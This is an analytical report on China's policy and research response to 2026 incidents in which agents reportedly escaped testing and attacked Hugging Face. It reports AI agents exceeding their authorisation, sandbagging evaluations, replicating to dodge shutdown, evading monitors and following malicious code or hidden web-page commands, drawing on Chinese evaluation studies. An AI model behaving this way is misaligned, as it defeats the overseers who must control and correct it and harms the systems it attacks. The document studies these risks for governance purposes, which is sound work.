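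Beijing had good reason to be suspicious of Amodei, who wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably take a call to slow down as a request to stay behind, because if both countries slowed equally, the American lead would remain, and the chip controls might widen it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China, having spent years narrowing the gap, was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI one of its main strategies for development.

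Washington was not united behind the idea either. Trump had called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" the week before he was due to meet Xi, so Beijing had little reason to treat Amodei's plan as an offer from the US government.

State media had begun attacking Anthropic before the proposal. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster, published a long essay on the company, which ChinaTalk translated in part. The channel accused Anthropic of helping Washington's AI arms race and of treating its own safety standards as the world's. It objected that American companies would always label their competitors "unsafe", and called for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both countries could accept. That call suggests the channel considered at least some of the danger real.

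### What Beijing seems to fear

One interpretation is that Chinese leaders fear loss of control but distrust American plans to prevent it. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, said that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, and pointed to Framework 3.0. This interpretation would explain why TC260 published the framework in the same month that the foreign ministry condemned fearmongering.

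The main evidence against this comes from the Shanghai conference. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought China and the United States were more likely to cooperate against criminals and terrorists who used AI.

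That evidence is good but early, because the conference ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Six weeks later, a senior CAC official warned about agents that attack real systems during tests. The laboratories' priorities may have changed much less, because a warning at a press conference doesn't give a company more staff or computing power for safety work.

A more cynical reading is that the language is mainly diplomatic. Xi was speaking to foreign leaders at a conference where China was promoting its new World AI Cooperation Organization, and a summit with Trump was approaching. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested in DigiChina that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing must engage with concerns that other countries share if it wants to claim global leadership. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

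Diplomacy probably explains why Xi chose that venue, but not the statements to Chinese audiences. The Ministry of State Security published its September warning on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and Wang Lihong spoke at a domestic press conference. TC260 had described loss of control as early as 2024. These statements also had propaganda value, because the models that escaped were American and a Chinese model had helped with the investigation. ChinaTalk reports that state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags on both points. Still, if the government had only wanted to embarrass OpenAI, it would not have needed to include recursive self-improvement in its own risk framework.

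Beijing may care more about political stability and dependence on foreign technology than either of these interpretations suggests. Chen put political security first among his six risks, and Wang ended her list with technological hegemony. Thorbecke reports that Beijing regards calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But Wang listed escapes from tests second and harmful content fourth, which suggests that censorship is not CAC's only real concern. Chen may have put political security first partly because his ministry's main task is to protect the Party from its enemies.

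Cybersecurity connects these fears, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to China whether an American spy directs it or it acts by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to. Chinese officials were also reminded that their own networks are vulnerable. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a program that could spread through WeChat and compromise millions of accounts. A leader could take such threats seriously without believing that AI might exterminate humanity.

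The authorities' actions support this interpretation better than the idea that they suddenly feared superintelligence. Between July and September, they issued warnings, gave users advice and published an advisory framework. Security companies exhibited platforms for supervising agents at the cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026). Most of these measures protect organisations that use AI or might be attacked. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said at the United Nations in August that his country was speeding up its research on a wider AI law, but this research does not create any duties for developers.

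ChinaTalk called Beijing's actual level of concern "murky". It judged that the government expected the cyberthreat to reach China eventually but did not yet consider it urgent. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither the Chinese nor the American government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Su thought China might respond better because the state has central authority over infrastructure and business.

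### Did officials apply the lesson to Chinese laboratories?

No Chinese official is known to have argued publicly that the government should oversee unreleased Chinese models because one might attack outsiders, as an American company's unreleased model had. Wang Lihong came closest when she described dangerous behaviour in safety evaluations, but she attributed it to unnamed technology giants and announced no duty for Chinese companies to report or control their tests. Officials may have raised the matter with developers in private.

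Framework 3.0 applies to Chinese developers, but it advises them to be careful rather than requiring outside checks. The Straits Times notes that, unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models, but neither provision ensures an outside check on a prototype that a company keeps to itself.

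According to Graylin and colleagues, news agencies and newspapers reported in July that the authorities had met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Arcesati could not tell whether such controls would come from concern about AI safety or from fear of losing valuable technology. A company could comply with such controls by keeping its model inside China, without making its test environment any safer.

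Some people in industry drew differing lessons for China. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said the most important lesson for the country's AI industry was that companies in critical fields need models they can run locally and control themselves. He also wanted strict limits on agents' permissions, network access and running time. Those limits would be just as useful in a developer's laboratory, but he was mainly advising companies that use agents.

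The clearest argument about unreleased models came on 28 October from Hu Naying, who helps run the safety governance department of CAICT's AI institute. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu wrote that AI risk management should cover research, testing, deployment and operation, and that someone should be clearly responsible for the safety of high-risk training and tests. Hu also called for more independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, better systems for reporting incidents, and stronger protection for model weights.

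Hu wrote that the incidents did not show that AI was generally out of control or had a will of its own, and that some test results did not directly measure the risk of everyday use because those tests had switched off the safeguards of public products. But Hu reported that CAICT's own tests had also found models exceeding their permissions, and wrote that China's methods for evaluating risks during research and testing still needed improvement. In Hu's view, an instruction such as "do not go online" was no substitute for isolating the network.

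These proposals would cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI. The requirement for independent testing before release might not apply to its prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release, but clear responsibility for high-risk tests would. Hu works for a research institute under MIIT and signed the article as an expert. The idea has therefore reached people who advise the ministry, but no ministry has yet adopted it as policy.

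## What Chinese researchers have tested, and where experts disagree

Chinese researchers were testing models for dangerous abilities well before the escapes of 2026. The most detailed results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, version 1.5) examines five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication (an AI system making working copies of itself). The laboratory published the first version of the report in July 2025.

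The laboratory chose 13 main models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though most experiments used only some of them. Outsiders could use or download all 13 when testing closed on 31 January 2026, so the results give no direct evidence about non-public models. An outside laboratory cannot test a developer's internal version of a model unless the developer grants access.

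### Red lines, yellow lines and internal use

The tests build on safety thresholds that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The two organisations set red lines, meaning outcomes they consider unacceptable, for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation, loss of control and other dangers. A yellow line is an early warning that a developer should strengthen its safeguards.

Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a companion document for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). In it, the thresholds sort models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with standard precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and a red-zone model calls for extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on its development or deployment. The zone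 depends on the model's abilities, where people use it, and who or what might cause harm. For example, a model that can write working malware is less dangerous on an isolated computer than on a website open to anyone.

In the first round of tests, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed every model in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. Version 1.5 reports scores without sorting the models into zones, so it is hard to tell whether any newer models are closer to a red line.

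These thresholds apply only partly to internal use. The framework recommends analysing risks before development and again before deployment, so a developer that followed it would examine a model that was not public. But internal deployment is not a separate stage in the companion document. The usual yellow-zone measures are also designed for developers with customers. According to Tse and colleagues, they include checking users' identities, restricting an online service's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. A company whose own engineers use a model to write code could adapt some of these measures, or treat the first day of internal use as deployment, but the framework is voluntary.

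### Cyberattacks

The laboratory tested hacking by connecting ten models to attack software and giving them 32 simulated targets. Seventeen targets were single computers with one known flaw. Seven were groups of computers, most of which mixed vulnerable machines with secure ones. Five were chains, in which the agent had to break into one machine to reach the next, and three had up-to-date firewalls. A model had five attempts at each target and needed only one success to pass. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. Groups and chains count for 30% each, and the other two types count for 20% each.

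Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total score, 0.335. It solved 59% of the single-computer tasks but earned only 13% of the marks for chains. No model completed the hardest chain, in which the agent had to cross from one network into another. According to the paper's text, no model got past a firewall, but its results table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's total should be about 0.27.

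Liu and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet carry out long attacks in several stages. That conclusion was out of date by July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Shanghai researchers could not have tested the internal prototype behind much of that attack. Their tests also limited each model to a single agent and 150 steps, whereas OpenAI's agents worked together in large numbers.

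The laboratory also tried using AI for defence by setting an attacking agent against a defending one. After five rounds, the defender had repaired 90% of the flaws without breaking the service. When the agents cooperated instead, the repair broke the service in up to 60% of cases by disabling the feature that contained the flaw.

### Persuasion and deception

In a persuasion experiment, ten models argued another AI model out of its opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second experiment, they influenced how other AI models voted 65% to 94% of the time. Larger models were not always better at this. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, changed far more votes than GPT-5.2.

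These rates depend on the model being persuaded as well as the model persuading it. Developers train models to be agreeable, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this makes them easy to sway. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on examples of how people resist persuasion, its average change of opinion fell by 62%. A high score against a compliant chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a model could manipulate voters. In an earlier experiment by the laboratory with human participants, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

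In the new work on deception, researchers tested whether a small amount of bad training data could make a model dishonest in general. They further trained four open-weight models on data that included wrong medical answers. They then asked each model a neutral question to establish what it took to be true, pressured it to say something else, and checked whether it contradicted that answer. Even when only 1% of the extra data was bad, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one Qwen model and 24 points in Seed-OSS. Cleaner data reduced the dishonesty but did not eliminate it.

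A developer can accidentally cause this kind of damage long before release, so the finding applies to unreleased models too. But the experiment measured false statements under pressure and did not show that a model had a secret goal or a plan for reaching it, which is what people usually mean by scheming.

The laboratory had earlier tested models for "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. The researchers told models to reach a particular score below their real ability, and the stronger models were better at following the instruction. This shows that capable models can hide what they can do, but not how often they would do so without being asked.

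### Agents that learn the wrong lessons

Most of the new tests under the heading "uncontrolled AI research" concern agents that change their own memories and tools while they work. This is narrower than the term suggests, since it sounds like AI systems designing their successors.

In one experiment, agents based on 11 models handled 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent had a memory of past actions and the feedback each one received. If refunds had pleased customers, for example, the agent might start offering refunds that nobody had authorised. On average, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in 10% of cases without the memory and 62.5% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model with no unsafe responses in any of the four fields. Each field had only about ten cases, so small differences between models mean little.

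Another experiment tested 371 cases in which an agent searched for useful code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and found a project containing malicious code. Every model used the code in at least 82% of cases. A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe helped some models greatly and others hardly at all.

The table shows results for six of the models. The memory column gives the average of the four fields.

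| Model | Hacking score | Changed another model's opinion | Changed another model's vote | Unsafe actions with memory | Used malicious code | Used it after a reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% | 0% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% | 77.5% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
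| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% | 65.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

No model was the safest on every measure. Claude was the best at hacking and one of the two most persuasive models, but it was the only one that did not learn bad behavior from its memory. Kimi K2 was poor at hacking but nearly always used the malicious code, even after the reminder. A regulator that wanted a single safety grade would have to decide which results mattered most.

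In one reassuring experiment, the laboratory let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. It then gave four models a set of rewritten instructions and tried to trick them with commands hidden in web pages. All four resisted at least as well as before, perhaps because many posts on Moltbook were about security. However, the test used only 30 attacks, and two of the models resisted just one more than before.

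None of these experiments had a model train another model. The closest earlier test compared how models behaved with and without being led to think they were being monitored. Most behaved similarly in both cases, but some advanced reasoning models were moderately less safe when they seemed to be unmonitored. This matters for internal deployment, where a company may rely on an AI system to help judge the safety of the next one.

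### Copying itself to stay running

The self-replication test put agents in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. Each agent had instructions to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. To finish the task, the agent had to notice the losses, decide to act, start at least one new copy, and then set up a separate service that the shutdown process would not reach.

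The laboratory tested 21 model variants. Eighteen started a new copy in at least some runs, but only seven completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash always started new copies, and in 80% of runs it tried to create more than three, yet it escaped in only 20%. Liu and colleagues considered this combination especially dangerous because the agent used up resources without solving the problem.

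The results are easy to exaggerate. AI Safety in China reports that the laboratory found a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication" in over half of 21 models in a related 2025 paper. But in the shutdown test, a human had told the agent to keep the service running and given it the necessary permissions, so a competent engineer might have done much the same. The agents made their copies from a ready-made software package inside the same cluster, and did not have to steal a model's weights or find computers elsewhere. The models were also old, with none newer than May 2025.

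The test is better evidence of poor judgement about resources than of a wish to survive. Such poor judgement is still a serious fault in an agent with broad permissions inside a company.

### Can separate tests predict a loss of control?

Readers of such results have to decide how worrying they are in combination. A model that lies under pressure may be too weak to do much harm, and a model that is skilled at hacking may be easy to supervise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Most of them work at Tsinghua University or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

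They scored 13 models on three factors: motives that conflict with what people want, the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores, because a model should be dangerous only if it has all three. For example, a model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for ability to cause harm and 0.1 for evasion has a total of 0.04. If better concealment raises its evasion score to 0.5, the total rises fivefold to 0.2, although the model is no more capable of causing harm.

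To check the method, the team wrote 400 test cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim in a simulation. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the aim and a second AI model, reviewing the record afterwards, missed it. Models with higher total scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

This is a strong correlation, but with only 13 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the team compared individual scenarios. Some agreement was also likely because the researchers built each scenario from the same traits they had scored. The study shows that simple tests can predict the results of more elaborate ones, but nobody can yet check either kind of test against a real loss of control.

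With this method, a developer could run the tests that need fewer resources on a model before letting its staff use it, and find out whether to work on the model's motives or on the company's own monitoring. For instance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the difference was in evading the monitor.

### CAICT's tests and its ranking of risks

CAICT, the institute under MIIT, has focused on more immediate dangers. In November 2025 it published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT rated the risk from one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The newsletter does not identify which models received each rating. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, names every model it tests.

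CAICT was mainly concerned that people without expert knowledge could use the models to attack computers. In tests, non-experts who described the program they wanted obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards.

The same institute published a report on AI safety that month. It ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, since they are likely but cause limited harm. It gave medium to low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a human mind. CAICT accepted that losing control could cause very severe harm, but thought this was unlikely in the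 near future and the technology was immature. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with China's laws, policies and values. The Chinese focus is changing. Besides the work in Shanghai and at Tsinghua, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has produced its own frontier risk tests (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench*).

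### How urgent is loss of control?

Other Chinese experts give loss of control much more weight. Li Yan heads a technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. In a 2025 interview summarised by AI Safety in China, she named two global dangers from new technology: losing control of advanced AI systems that teach themselves, and technological uncertainty that could cause the great powers to misjudge each other, with no reliable way to manage the crisis. Li also sharply criticised American policy, so her concern about AI did not come from sympathy with Washington.

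Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that AI systems which repeatedly improve themselves could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has argued that China must not develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks affect whole systems.

The two sides agree that a loss of control could be disastrous, and disagree mainly about how to treat a danger that may not be close. CAICT's ranking of risks by near-term likelihood makes sense for a ministry with limited staff and money, because criminals can already use coding models to write malware. It also avoids building rules around a kind of AI that does not exist yet. But the ranking leaves out how long it takes to prepare. If reliable safeguards needed five years of work and the danger might arrive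 in three, a low risk this year would not justify waiting.

Huang and colleagues make the related argument that people can fully observe a loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to regain it. A government that waits for clear evidence could therefore miss its chance to act. But the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster, so the argument depends heavily on tests that can show whether the danger is growing.

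The available measurements suggest that the risk of losing control of AI is growing. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. A summary of the results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported that the highest score for loss-of-control risk had risen by 50% in a year, compared with 31% for cyberattacks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI campaigns for more attention to these risks, and its scores can't be read directly as probabilities of disaster.

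The escapes of 2026 seem to have changed what experts recommend more than how they rank the risks. The clearest evidence comes from two reports by the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises. The 2025 report, according to AI Safety in China, warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* came out in November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, yet it identifies crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes catastrophic risks as too poorly understood to say what might trigger them, and calls for "forward-looking assessment".

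However, the 2026 report recommends early action where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It advises developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the means to take over from a system or shut it down. Several CAICT staff, including Hu Naying, contributed to the report, but it does not represent any institution's position.

In an October article, Hu called for clear responsibility during high-risk tests, a more immediate demand than the long-term monitoring CAICT recommended in 2025. But Hu also cautioned against reading too much into the incidents, which is consistent with CAICT's earlier ranking. CAICT is not known to have revised that ranking. Li and Zheng had given their warnings before the escapes, and the escapes supported their case.

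### From research to official documents

Chinese experts have good access to the people who write official documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the 2025 risk framework lists leading research laboratories in its acknowledgements. When that version appeared, CAC's website carried a commentary by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory. China Daily quotes Wang as calling the framework's new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

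Researchers' access to officials does not prove that they influence policy. TC260's first framework included loss of control and self-copying AI in September 2024, ten months before the laboratory published its first report on these tests. On those risks, officials and researchers may have drawn on the same international debate. Officials can also influence researchers. Huang and colleagues cite the 2025 framework as one reason for studying loss of control.

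Recursive self-improvement is a better example of an idea moving from experts into an official text. Zheng's briefing and public warning came more than a year before TC260 included the same danger in the preface to Framework 3.0. Zheng and other scientists may have brought the issue to officials' attention, but the timing doesn't prove it, because what Zheng told the Politburo is not public and American developers were discussing self-improvement at the same time.

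The laboratory's thresholds have had less visible success. TC260's grading scheme is based on how many users a system has, while the laboratory considers who or what could cause harm. The laboratory's approach would be much more useful for an unreleased model.

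## The national policy on AI agents of May 2026

In October 2025, DigiChina still described China's specific regulation of agents as "nascent". Early in 2026, OpenClaw became popular and several government bodies warned about it, according to AI Safety in China.

CAC, the state planner and MIIT issued the Agent Opinions on 8 May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation, this was the first time Chinese regulators treated agents as a subject in their own right rather than as another use of language models.

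Most of the policy is about spreading agents through the economy. Of its 38 numbered items, 19 describe places to use agents, from farms to courts, and ten deal with safety and governance. Many of those ten call for research and set no requirement. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The Agent Opinions help carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for an adoption rate above 70% for agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

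Beijing also seems to regard agents as a strategic asset. A little over two weeks before the Agent Opinions appeared, the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

### Three kinds of decision

The most specific safety idea is in item 6, which divides the decisions that come up while an agent works into three kinds: those only the user may make, those the agent may make only with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make on its own. The three agencies want clear boundaries between these kinds, but they gave no examples and did not say who should set the boundaries.

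Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to handle its bills. A timber supplier sends a bill for 8,000 yuan. The agent drafts a payment order, schedules it for Friday and then pays.

The company could reasonably leave the drafting to the agent, because no money moves and an accountant can correct mistakes. Scheduling matters a little more, since a late payment may incur a fee and an early one may leave too little money in the account. The accountant might therefore give the agent standing permission to schedule any bill under 10,000 yuan from a known supplier.

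Payment is harder to classify. The company could reserve payment decisions for the accountant, who would approve every transfer. Or it could authorise the agent in advance to pay any bill that matches an order and stays under the limit, which would save a lot of time. The company would still be wise to let only a person accept a change in a supplier's bank details.

The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides autonomously and the right to make the final decision. The accountant can therefore overrule it even on matters that the company has left to the agent. Rejecting a draft is easy, but overruling a payment achieves little once the money has gone, so in practice the right to make the final decision would require notice beforehand and enough time to cancel. The agencies set no such period, and they did not say whether a record that the accountant can read afterwards would satisfy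 the right to know.

Human approval has weaknesses. If the agent copies the wrong account number into a draft payment, the accountant may approve it because it looks normal. An accountant who has to approve 200 payments a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The agencies partly address these weaknesses elsewhere in the policy by calling for rules built into agents, tools that detect and block improper behaviour, and records that people can verify, possibly using blockchain.

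Geopolitechs compares the three kinds of decision to the European debate about "meaningful human control" and predicts that ordinary product features will raise regulatory questions. For example, a company that sells an agent may have to justify letting it delete files or email customers without asking first.

### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

Item 11 sets out how strictly officials should regulate different agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the sector's own regulator would decide where companies may use agents. They could also require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer companies to assess themselves and report information, with further checks by online platforms and industry bodies.

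The item does not list the sensitive sectors. Healthcare, transport, media and public security are likely candidates, because the agencies support mandatory standards in them elsewhere. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of agents in finance, energy, government services and the courts, where companies would need test results and outside evaluations as well as a capable model.

The furniture company's agent would probably count as office software. If a bank used the same agent to approve loans, it would come under the financial regulator. This makes sense because a bad loan decision can ruin a customer, while a mistake with a timber bill mostly hurts the company that made it. But an office agent can also do serious harm if it has access to all of a company's accounts and passwords. A regulator could put such an agent in a stricter class because the agencies named "potential impacts"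 as a criterion alongside the setting.

### What the policy binds

The Agent Opinions set no effective date and no fines. They mostly say that the authorities should "explore", "study", "encourage" or "support" something. The last part assigns implementation to the three agencies and other relevant authorities, and a CAC official told reporters that they would improve supporting policies next. Xinhua calls the document "guidelines" in English.

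Separate rules on humanlike interaction services, which CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April, became enforceable on 15 July 2026. Some advice to companies mistakenly gives that date for the Agent Opinions. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the rules cover services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require parental consent for users under 14. Productivity assistants are exempt, so the furniture company's agent would fall outside these rules too.

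The documents are easy to confuse because lawyers often discuss them together. *China's new AI rules*, by Zhao, groups developments on ethics, agents and humanlike AI under July 2026. TC260 also published an advisory guideline on agents that month.

Companies that build or run agents do have binding duties on many of the same subjects under other laws and rules, as the table shows.

| Subject in the Agent Opinions | Where binding duties come from |
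|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Security of networks and data | Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law |
| Emotional dependence on AI companions | Rules on humanlike interaction services |
| Ethics review | Measures issued by MIIT and nine other bodies |
| Filing before a public generative AI service starts | Interim Measures |
| The three kinds of decision | No specific rule known |

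If the furniture company's agent sent a customer's personal details to a stranger, a regulator could act under the privacy law. If the agent paid a bill that the accountant had reserved for herself, the company might have a contract claim against the seller, but a regulator could not impose a penalty under the Agent Opinions. Even the filing, tests and recalls in item 11 depend on existing laws, regulations and standards.

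Mandatory standards could change this. For example, if the authorities wrote the three kinds of decision into a mandatory standard for healthcare, a company selling an agent to hospitals would have to follow it. The agencies have only said they support such standards.

### Eleven threats and a way to intervene

TC260 had started work on the technical detail before it added an appendix on agents to Framework 3.0 in September. In the spring it published a 90-page report on agent safety. The report groups the risks by four abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with countermeasures for each.

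AI Safety in China notes that the report focuses on near-term problems, including data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others. In the furniture company, a misread bill could cause a wrong stock count, which could lead a second agent to order more timber.

The countermeasures include limits on agents' autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", presumably ways for people to interrupt an agent or take over from it. According to the newsletter, these suggest some concern about losing human control. They would also be useful against ordinary faults, such as an agent ordering too much timber.

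People disagree about how reassuring such mechanisms are. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think warnings about runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". In their view, people can still limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is a good argument about the furniture company's agent. If the bank refuses to transfer more than 10,000 yuan a day, the agent can't lose more than that each day, whatever mistakes it makes.

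But the argument depends on limits that the agent cannot get around. A bank's limit is hard to change from a customer's computer, whereas a highly capable coding agent may be able to attack the software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did. The experts' argument is therefore weakest for the most capable agents, which a developer is likely to have before anyone else.

TC260's report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. They cover subjects such as security testing and cooperation between agents. The first is likely to be a basic security framework. Until the authorities adopt these standards and make some of them mandatory, companies can treat the report as advice.

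### Identities for agents

On 26 June, the State Administration for Market Regulation published a national standard for connecting AI agents to one another. It aims to create a single identity management system for all AI agents, according to Cao (2026) in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Its seven parts include ones on the overall architecture, identity codes and the use of tools. Others cover how agents find one another and work together, according to Li (2026) in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*.

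With such a system, the furniture company's agent could check that the agent asking for payment belongs to the timber supplier. The Agent Opinions had proposed something similar in May, with registration platforms where people could look up who developed an agent, how it is deployed and what certificates it has.

The standard also has a commercial purpose. State television reported that companies would be able to plug in standard components, reducing their costs and helping them launch products sooner. The Agent Opinions ask officials to promote standards for connecting agents, and mention mandatory standards only for particular sectors. The identity standard is therefore probably voluntary for most companies.

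An identity can help people find out who is responsible for an agent, but it does not make the agent behave well. An agent with a valid identity can still misunderstand its task. An agent that breaks into a website has no reason to identify itself, and it might steal another agent's identity. The system would be most useful if important websites and services refused to deal with agents that could not identify themselves.

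### The industry's promises

The Agent Opinions encourage industry associations and large companies to write rules for themselves. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the China Internet Association released a pact in July on protecting personal information in agents, and that Baidu was among the companies involved.

A broader pact followed on 4 November at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen. CAICT led the 20 founding organisations, and Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also joined. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four mainly promote the industry through shared infrastructure, compatibility between systems, use in factories and shops, and wide access to the technology. The other four concern trust between agents, cybersecurity, companies'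 internal oversight and user protection.

The founders promised to take the lead in carrying out the measures. A company that publicly broke this promise could damage its relations with CAICT, and perhaps with MIIT, so the pact carries more weight than a private promise. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company has improved its internal oversight.

The Agent Opinions also suggest a voluntary credit system, in which industry bodies would rate companies and take action against those that abused the technology or hid information about defects. Customers might avoid an agent seller with a poor rating, but this pressure would not apply to a developer that keeps its agent in-house.

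### Agents that only their developer uses

The Agent Opinions can be read as a policy on products in use. On that reading, a powerful coding agent that an AI company builds and runs only on its own computers is outside their main concern. The agencies call agents an important form of AI "products and services". When the Cyberspace Administration of China explained the policy to reporters, its examples were phone assistants, agents that manage people's devices, and agents in the cloud. Recalls and ratings also make sense only for a product that has reached customers. Item 16 mentions agents for software engineering, but as something industry should develop.

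Other passages support a broader reading. The first principle in the Agent Opinions is that safety should run through "the entire process" of research and development, deployment and promotion, in the translation by the China newsletter Sinocism. The agencies want security standards that begin with development, and guardrails that work in private as well as public settings. They also list loss of operational control among the risks that agent security must address. They define an agent by what a system can do, regardless of who uses it, and make no exception for internal use.

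The broader reading fits the wording better. A developer that ignored safety while building an agent would go against the policy's first principle, even if it never launched the agent. But the policy gives outsiders no way to find out. The agencies did not ask developers to tell anyone about an agent in internal use, submit it to an outside test or report an escape. They did name specific tools, such as filing and recalls, for products in sensitive sectors.

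It is also unclear how strictly officials would treat the coding agent. AI development is not among the sectors for which the agencies support mandatory standards. The text allows officials to regard the agent as office software, in which case the company would mostly assess itself. They could also argue that it belongs in a stricter class because its ability to attack other companies' systems gives it a large potential impact. No public decision on such a case is known.

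The three kinds of decision fit awkwardly when a developer uses agents internally, because the company's engineers would be the users and the company would decide what the agent may do and whether it had kept to those limits. Item 6 requires agents to stay within their users' authorisation, which OpenAI's agents failed to do.

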